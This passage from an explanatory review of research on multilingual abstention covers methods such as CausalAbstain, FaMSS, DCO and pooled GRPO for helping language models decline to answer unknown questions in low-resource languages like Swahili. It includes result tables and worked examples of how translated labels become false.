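Whenever the comments in a language reverse the majority verdict, their indirect effect is larger than the direct effect. The program therefore ignores the comments only if the majority verdict in each of the three languages matches the one without comments. In that case, at least six of the nine verdicts with comments also match it, so ignoring the comments doesn't change the decision. As described, CausalAbstain is equivalent to a majority vote of the nine verdicts.

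Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that the full method scored 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than a vote using only the verdicts with comments. Those differences must come from random variation between runs or from an implementation detail they don't describe. Any advantage over the 2024 method more likely comes from taking nine verdicts instead of one, or from the choice of languages, which they tuned for each question language on 100 held-out questions.

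The table gives abstain accuracy in percent, written as high- and medium-resource → low-resource languages, with four languages in each group.

| Model and test | Asking for confidence | 2024 method | CausalAbstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-13B, MMLU | 55.7 → 50.7 | 53.8 → 56.1 | 52.9 → 56.1 |
| Aya-13B, HellaSwag | 51.9 → 50.3 | 50.0 → 55.6 | 59.2 → 63.2 |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 44.7 → 59.6 | 57.0 → 47.1 | 57.8 → 55.5 |
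| ChatGPT, HellaSwag | 52.6 → 60.3 | 59.3 → 50.3 | 63.1 → 53.4 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 22.9 → 45.6 | 79.0 → 66.0 | 78.8 → 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, HellaSwag | 29.3 → 43.9 | 76.8 → 69.2 | 79.2 → 71.6 |

In the low-resource languages, CausalAbstain matched the 2024 method in one comparison and beat it by 2.4 to 8.4 points in the others. With ChatGPT, asking for a confidence score did better than either method. With GPT-4o, asking for a confidence score led to the right decision about whether to answer on only 23% of MMLU questions in the high- and medium-resource languages, which is worse than deciding at random. This suggests a poorly set threshold, and a weak baseline makes the newer methods look better.

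Across all eight languages, ChatGPT scored 58.8% on HellaSwag when the feedback was all in English and 58.3% when it was in related languages. GPT-4o and Aya did better with feedback in related languages, by 3.1 and 3.5 points respectively.

### What it costs, and how far the results extend

Sun and colleagues count five model calls per question for the 2024 method: one for the answer, three for the comments and one for the decision. Asking a model whether its answer is true takes two. They count ten for CausalAbstain, but this seems to leave out some steps, because the answer, the three verdicts without comments and the nine comments already make 13. The total is 22 if each verdict on a comment is a separate call.

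Feng and colleagues acknowledge that feedback requires extra computation, but point out that a small multilingual model can write the comments for a much larger one, which adds little. The three comments can also be generated in parallel, so the user waits for three steps instead of five. A developer could reduce computation further by requesting comments only on answers with middling confidence, although neither study tested this. Feedback still adds computation for every question, whereas a developer does abstention training once.

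A harder problem is that models write their worst comments in the languages where they are most needed. The best-supported remedy is to have a more multilingual model write the comments, since results improved when Aya wrote them for GPT-4. Taking several verdicts probably helps too, because a single bad comment then has less influence.

Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are easier than recalling a fact. Machine translation may have made the questions easier still, as Du and colleagues found with other tests. Feng and colleagues also used Belebele, a reading test translated by people. On Belebele, related-language comments scored 63.9% in the low-resource languages, 2.2 points above the best existing method, but 79.1% in the high-resource ones, 2.3 points below the best. This suggests that the low-resource gain isn't only due to machine translation. But Belebele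 is also multiple-choice, and every low-resource language in the main comparisons is from South Asia. The results may not hold for Swahili, whose close relatives have even less text.

Replications on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The newest models Sun and colleagues tested date from 2024, and their results for the original method are mixed. It was the best existing method on GPT-4o, but with Llama 3.2 it scored 47.9% on MMLU, the lowest of the five existing methods they compared. With Phi-4 it scored 51.4%, behind the 53.1% from asking the model whether its answer was true. CausalAbstain scored 56.5% with Llama 3.2 and 54.7% with Phi-4. In Duwal's *MKA*, a related method, a model abstains when its answers in several languages disagree.

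Better multilingual models would write better comments but might benefit less from them. Neither study tested a model that had already learned in English to say "I don't know". If such a model declined too few questions in Swahili, comments could catch some of its wrong answers. They could not help with questions it wrongly declined, because the procedure requires a proposed answer to comment on. To correct those, a developer would have to ask the model to answer anyway or add other languages to the training.

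## Training on several languages

The simplest way to add Swahili to abstention training is to translate the English examples along with their "I don't know" labels. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, and the model gets 600 right in English, 350 in Swahili and 320 in both (these numbers are invented too). The English labels train the model to answer the 600 questions it gets right in English and decline the other 400. The table shows how well these labels match the model's results in Swahili.

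| Translated label | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 320 | **280** |
| "I don't know" | **30** | 370 |

The figures in bold are counts of false labels. These labels train the model to answer 280 questions it gets wrong in Swahili and to decline 30 it gets right, so 31% of the labels are false.

A model that followed these labels perfectly would answer 600 Swahili questions and get 280 of them wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, it would score −520, whereas declining every question would score 0. Training examples usually include the correct answer, so the model might learn some of the 280 missing facts. Those facts wouldn't help with questions outside the training set, and the model would have learned to answer those in Swahili whenever it knew the answer in English.

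A developer could avoid this by testing the model and making new labels in each language. Other researchers have trained models on a few languages and relied on transfer to the rest. Some have instead trained models to match English in their other languages, which would make the English labels fit those languages better.

### Testing and relabelling in each language

A developer can still translate the questions and reference answers, but has to make new labels for each language by asking the model each translated question several times and grading its answers. For 1,000 questions in 12 languages, with ten attempts each, the model would generate 120,000 answers. Most of this work is computation, but speakers of each language should check a sample of the grading.

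The difference between the model's accuracy in the two languages is the minimum share of translated labels that are false. In the example, it is 60% − 35%, or 25%, and the true share is higher because the model knows some answers only in Swahili. For Llama in Kyriakou and colleagues' Japanese test, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 24% (38% − 14%), though the grader missed some correct answers. A developer could estimate the share directly by asking the model 200 questions in both languages. If 31% of the labels disagreed, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

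After relabelling, 65% of the Swahili labels are "I don't know", compared with 40% of the English ones, so a model could match most of the Swahili labels by declining every question in Swahili. Differences like this may be one reason why fine-tuning on NoMIRACL pushed Llama-3 towards always answering in some languages and always declining in others. The developer could balance the Swahili set by using all 350 known questions and 350 of the unknown ones. The model might then decline too rarely, so the developer would need to check its threshold for declining on questions with the natural mix of known and unknown.

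Developers can also combine translated examples with newly made ones. *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this for models that answer questions about images, using DPO on both translated English preference pairs and pairs made in other languages. For abstention, a developer could test the model in the new language and keep the translated labels that the test confirmed.

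Relabelling trains the model directly on when to abstain in each language. None of the methods below includes examples of abstention.

### Training on a few languages

More languages are not always better, according to Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*. Their method, FaMSS, chooses a few languages to train on in four steps:

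1. Give the model the same sentences in every language and measure how far apart its hidden states are at each layer. Use the layer where the languages are closest on average (layer 14 in Gemma-7B).
2. Group the languages that are closest together at that layer.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each language, and add up how much closer this brings all the languages to English.
4. From each group, choose the language with the largest total.

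After selecting German, Chinese and Arabic, Liu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 18,000 translations from English into these languages, mostly of factual Wikipedia passages. They added about 1,900 English passages to help the model retain more of what it had already learned. Like the translated question pairs that Xiao and colleagues used, this training data had no labels for what the model could answer.

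They tested the models in nine languages on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model graded whether each reply was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the share of uninformative replies is a rough measure of abstention. The main score, the share of replies that are both truthful and informative, rose from 22.2% to 31.9% for Gemma-7B, from 31.5% to 37.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.5% to 31.0% for Mistral-7B.

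The table gives Gemma's results in percent, before → after. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Language | True and informative | Uninformative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.7 → 37.8 | 50.8 → 40.8 | 23.5 → 21.4 |
| German (trained) | 19.7 → 45.9 | 66.1 → 39.0 | 14.2 → 15.1 |
| Chinese (trained) | 27.8 → 41.7 | 43.5 → 23.4 | 28.7 → 34.9 |
| Arabic (trained) | 19.7 → 25.2 | 58.1 → 54.1 | 22.2 → 20.7 |
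| French | 17.7 → 22.2 | 67.8 → 64.1 | 14.5 → 13.7 |
| Spanish | 17.1 → 23.6 | 70.4 → 62.5 | 12.5 → 13.9 |
| Russian | 21.5 → 30.8 | 59.0 → 43.8 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Japanese | 34.6 → 40.1 | 36.2 → 21.1 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Thai | 15.8 → 19.7 | 61.9 → 50.1 | 22.3 → 30.2 |
| Average | 22.2 → 31.9 | 57.1 → 44.3 | 20.7 → 23.8 |

Gemma's main score rose in every language, including those left out of the training, but largely because it gave fewer uninformative replies. Its false answers also became more common on average. The share of its informative replies that were true rose from 52% to 57% overall, but fell slightly in Japanese and Thai. For Llama, this share barely changed (44% to 45%). With a 3-point penalty for each false answer, Gemma's average score per 100 questions would be about −40 both before and after the training.

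FaMSS therefore made the models answer more often and Gemma's answers somewhat more accurate. The improvement could come from new facts in the Wikipedia passages or from better access to facts the model already had. Liu, Wu and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so it is unclear whether the models got better at separating true from false. A developer who used FaMSS after abstention training would need to check that the model still declined often enough.

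Gemma's average score was 25.0% after training on Arabic alone, 31.9% with the three selected languages and 26.3% with all eight. The larger sets contained more data, so a lack of examples can't explain the drop from three languages to eight. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that training on one language could push another further from English, as French did to Chinese. They compared the sets on the same questions they used for their main results, so the advantage of three languages may be smaller on other tests. None of the nine languages has as little text as Swahili.

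English may not be the best single language to train on. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in each of 11 languages and found that English was often not the best source for transfer. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Training in Swahili also helped other languages, but substantially less. Training only in English worked well for safety refusals, so the best source language may depend on the task as well as the model.

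### Using English evidence as an anchor

If a model can tell true claims from false ones in English, it may be possible to train it to make the same judgements in Hindi. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how strongly a model's probabilities favour a claim y with

E(y) = log q(y | true) − log q(y | false)

where q(y | true) is the probability the model gives to the text of the claim after a prompt that describes a factual statement, and q(y | false) is the same after a prompt that describes a non-factual one. They adjust both for length and average over five pairs of prompts. A positive score is evidence that the claim is true.

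Across 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, this score had an average AUROC of 0.778 in English, 0.708 in German and 0.581 in Hindi. When Srey and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities, the calibration error was lower in Hindi (0.060) than in English (0.158). About half the claims were true, so probabilities near 50% were enough for good calibration, and the lower error in Hindi isn't a sign of better judgement.

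To improve the Hindi scores, they fine-tuned the model on pairs of translated claims, with the loss

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ E(yᵢ in Hindi) − E₀(yᵢ in English) ]²

where N is the number of claims and E₀ is the English score from a frozen copy of the original model. Only the Hindi score can change the loss, and nobody has to label the claims as true or false.

Suppose the two adjusted log-probabilities of a claim are −1.0 and −1.4 in English, and −3.0 and −2.9 in Hindi. The English score is 0.4 and the Hindi score is −0.1, so the loss is 0.25. Training can reduce this loss to zero by, for example, moving the Hindi values to −2.8 and −3.2, which leaves the Hindi text much less probable than the English. Srey and colleagues compared this loss with one that makes both Hindi log-probabilities match the English ones. In the example, that loss would be 3.1, mostly because the model assigns Hindi text lower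 probability in general, regardless of whether the claim is true.

The table gives AUROC on claims left out of the training.

| Model and language | English reference | Before | After matching both probabilities | After matching the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, German | 0.839 | 0.774 | 0.699 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Hindi | 0.839 | 0.514 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, German | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.759 | 0.874 |
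| Qwen3.5-4B, Hindi | 0.879 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.705 |

Training to match only the score improved discrimination in all four cases. In Hindi, it closed 44% of the gap to English for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one. Accuracy on a reading test changed by about 1 point at most. This is the most direct evidence that training can help a model separate true from false in a weaker language, which changing the threshold can't do.

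The main weakness of these results as evidence about abstention is that the models judged claims written by someone else, not their own answers. Srey and colleagues also trained a separate set of adjustments for each language and topic, so the results don't show whether the improvement carries over to new topics. The loss treats the English score as correct, so if a model recognises a local fact only in Hindi, training will move its Hindi score towards the mistaken English one.

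Srey and colleagues also had the larger model write short biographies of 50 people in Hindi. After training on the score, correct claims per biography rose from 3.2 to 3.6 and wrong ones fell from 8.5 to 7.3. After matching both probabilities, the biographies contained fewer claims, with 2.7 correct and 5.6 wrong. Both methods raised the share of claims that were correct, but about two thirds were still wrong. They did not test whether the model would say "I don't know".

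### Training languages to agree

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) trains a model to favour the same answers in different languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define the target for each language as

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · ρ′(y | x)^β

where ρ(y | x) is the original model's probability for answer y to question x, ρ′(y | x) is its probability for the translated answer to the translated question, and β sets how much the other language counts. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The method needs translations but no correct answers.

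Suppose a model chooses among three cities with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in English, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in Swahili. With β = 1 in both directions, the target probabilities in both languages are about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.06. The first city has the highest target probability because the model was surer in English than in Swahili. If the model was confidently wrong in English, DCO would spread the error to Swahili.

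DCO may also require a new abstention threshold. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.6 in both languages, the target becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The model's confidence rises even though training added no information about the answer. Agreement between languages also becomes less useful as a sign of correctness, which could weaken methods such as Duwal's that abstain when the languages disagree.

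Training a model to give the same answer in every language can make it less accurate. *CALM* (2025) trains every language towards the answer that the model gives in most of them, even when that answer is wrong. When Liu, Qi and colleagues applied CALM to Llama-3.1-8B, consistency between languages rose by 3.0 points, but accuracy outside English fell by 5.0. They suggest that near-random answers in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba made the majority answer less reliable. DCO, by contrast, raised consistency by 9.4 points and accuracy outside English by 7.6.

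von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared DCO with three other methods on about 59,000 multiple-choice questions, each in the same 12 languages. They used OLMo-2-7B, which developers trained mainly on English, and Qwen2.5-7B, which is more multilingual. One of the other methods was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another, CM-Align, trains each language towards the model's behaviour in English.

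The last was a version of GRPO that pools rewards across languages. For each question, the model generates eight sets of 12 answers, with one answer per language in each set. A correct option earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and a reply that matches none of the options loses 0.5. A set with all 12 answers correct earns 1 extra point. Pooling is meant to focus training on facts the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

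The table gives the original models' scores in percent and the change in percentage points after each kind of training. In the free-form test, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

| Model and training | Multiple choice in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | Free-form, 7 trained languages | Free-form, 10 unseen languages | Right in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
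| OLMo, original | 37.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| – supervised | +3.7 | +1.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| – DCO | +2.0 | +6.3 | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| – CM-Align | +1.1 | +11.8 | +8.9 | +2.6 |
| – pooled GRPO | +1.4 | +8.4 | +5.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen, original | 42.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 5.3 |
| – supervised | +5.8 | +2.8 | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| – DCO | +5.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +6.5 |
| – CM-Align | +1.8 | +5.6 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| – pooled GRPO | +3.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 | +2.4 |

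DCO improved consistency the most on both models but did not improve Qwen's free-form answers. CM-Align gave the best free-form results on OLMo, and pooled GRPO gave the best on Qwen. Following English therefore seems to suit a model that is much stronger in English. Gains in choosing among options did not reliably predict gains in free-form recall, which is closer to what a model does when it has to decide whether to say "I don't know".

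With pooled GRPO, OLMo's free-form accuracy rose in 15 of the 17 languages and fell slightly in Greek and Hebrew. In Arabic, for example, it rose from 7.9% to 20.7%. The free-form test did not include Swahili, Bengali or Indonesian, so it doesn't measure how well these gains extend to languages with little text.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the model expressing facts it already had. In one Spanish example, the original OLMo's later layers ranked "London" highly but not "Londres", and after GRPO "Londres" ranked above "London". For abstention, such a question still counts as newly known in Spanish.

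Von Rad and colleagues did not measure confidence or abstention, and their reward would discourage abstention. "I don't know" matches none of the options, so it loses 0.5 points, while a wrong guess loses nothing. A developer could change the rewards to −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know". The bonus would also have to reward the right decision in each language, because a correct set of responses might contain an answer in English and "sijui" ("I don't know") in Swahili.

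Training on translated text can also lower accuracy. When von Rad and colleagues trained Qwen on translated talks, before applying any of the four methods, its free-form accuracy fell by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the unseen ones. FaMSS also used translations and had better results, perhaps because it presented them as translation tasks and added English text to limit forgetting.

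### The comparison nobody has made

As of October 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model to abstain in several languages and compared it with one trained only in English on the same number of examples. Du and colleagues' comparison comes closest. It found no clear advantage for multilingual training, but its decision models never learn to say "I don't know".

Research on error detection gives more support to multilingual training. When Datta and colleagues trained one of their error detectors only on English, its AUROC for questions about capitals fell by more than 19% in German and 34% in Urdu. When they trained it on all five languages, it came within 3 points of detectors trained in the test language. However, the multilingual training set was also larger, because it combined the data from every language. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites an earlier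 finding that calibration examples in several languages partly corrected confidence outside English.

A fair test of abstention training could start with 12,000 questions and train three versions of a model:

- **English only:** all the questions in English, with English labels.
- **Relabelled:** the same questions divided equally among 12 languages, with labels made by testing the model in each question's language.
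- **Translated:** the same division, with the original English labels.

Comparing the relabelled version with the English-only one would show whether multilingual training helps more than the same amount of English training. Comparing it with the translated version would show how much the new labels help. Using 1,000 questions in all 12 languages would also give 12,000 examples, but they would cover far fewer facts, which could hide a benefit from the extra languages.

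### How better recall makes labels out of date

A label such as "I don't know" describes what a model could answer when it was tested, so some labels become false if later training changes the model's answers. Suppose a developer uses one of the methods above to improve recall, and the model now gets 450 of the 1,000 Swahili questions right instead of 350. It might have gained 130 answers and lost 30, which would make 160 of the earlier Swahili labels false. Of these, 130 would be "I don't know" labels on questions the model can now answer. If the model has already had abstention training, it may still answer "sijui" to those questions, and the user will see little of the improvement.

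Many answers can change even when the net change in accuracy is small. Liu, Qi and colleagues used DCO on English and Swahili, with weights that kept the English answers fairly stable. Accuracy in Swahili rose by 4.2 points, but 54.2% of the Swahili answers changed, compared with 18.7% of the English ones. Some changes only replaced one wrong answer with another, which leaves the label true. But if 20% of the answers went from wrong to right and 16% from right to wrong, 36% of the earlier labels would be false.

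Teaching a model new facts in English can also expand its knowledge more in some languages than in others. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model learned facts from English text without seeing any Persian text about the same subjects, and it could not access most of those facts in Persian. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) found that new facts transferred more easily to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones. In the example, suppose the model learned 100 more of the answers in English and could give 40 of them in Swahili. Even if the developer updated the English labels, the share of false labels after translation would rise from 31% to 37%.

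A developer should therefore improve recall first, then test the model in each language, and only then train it to abstain. The model should be tested again after any later training that affects its factual answers. Reinforcement learning methods such as KARL avoid some of this work because they score the model's current answers, but using them in Swahili would still require Swahili questions, reference answers and a reliable grader. Gao and colleagues also saw training with simpler rewards collapse into constant abstention. That risk would be greater in Swahili, because more groups of answers would contain no correct one.
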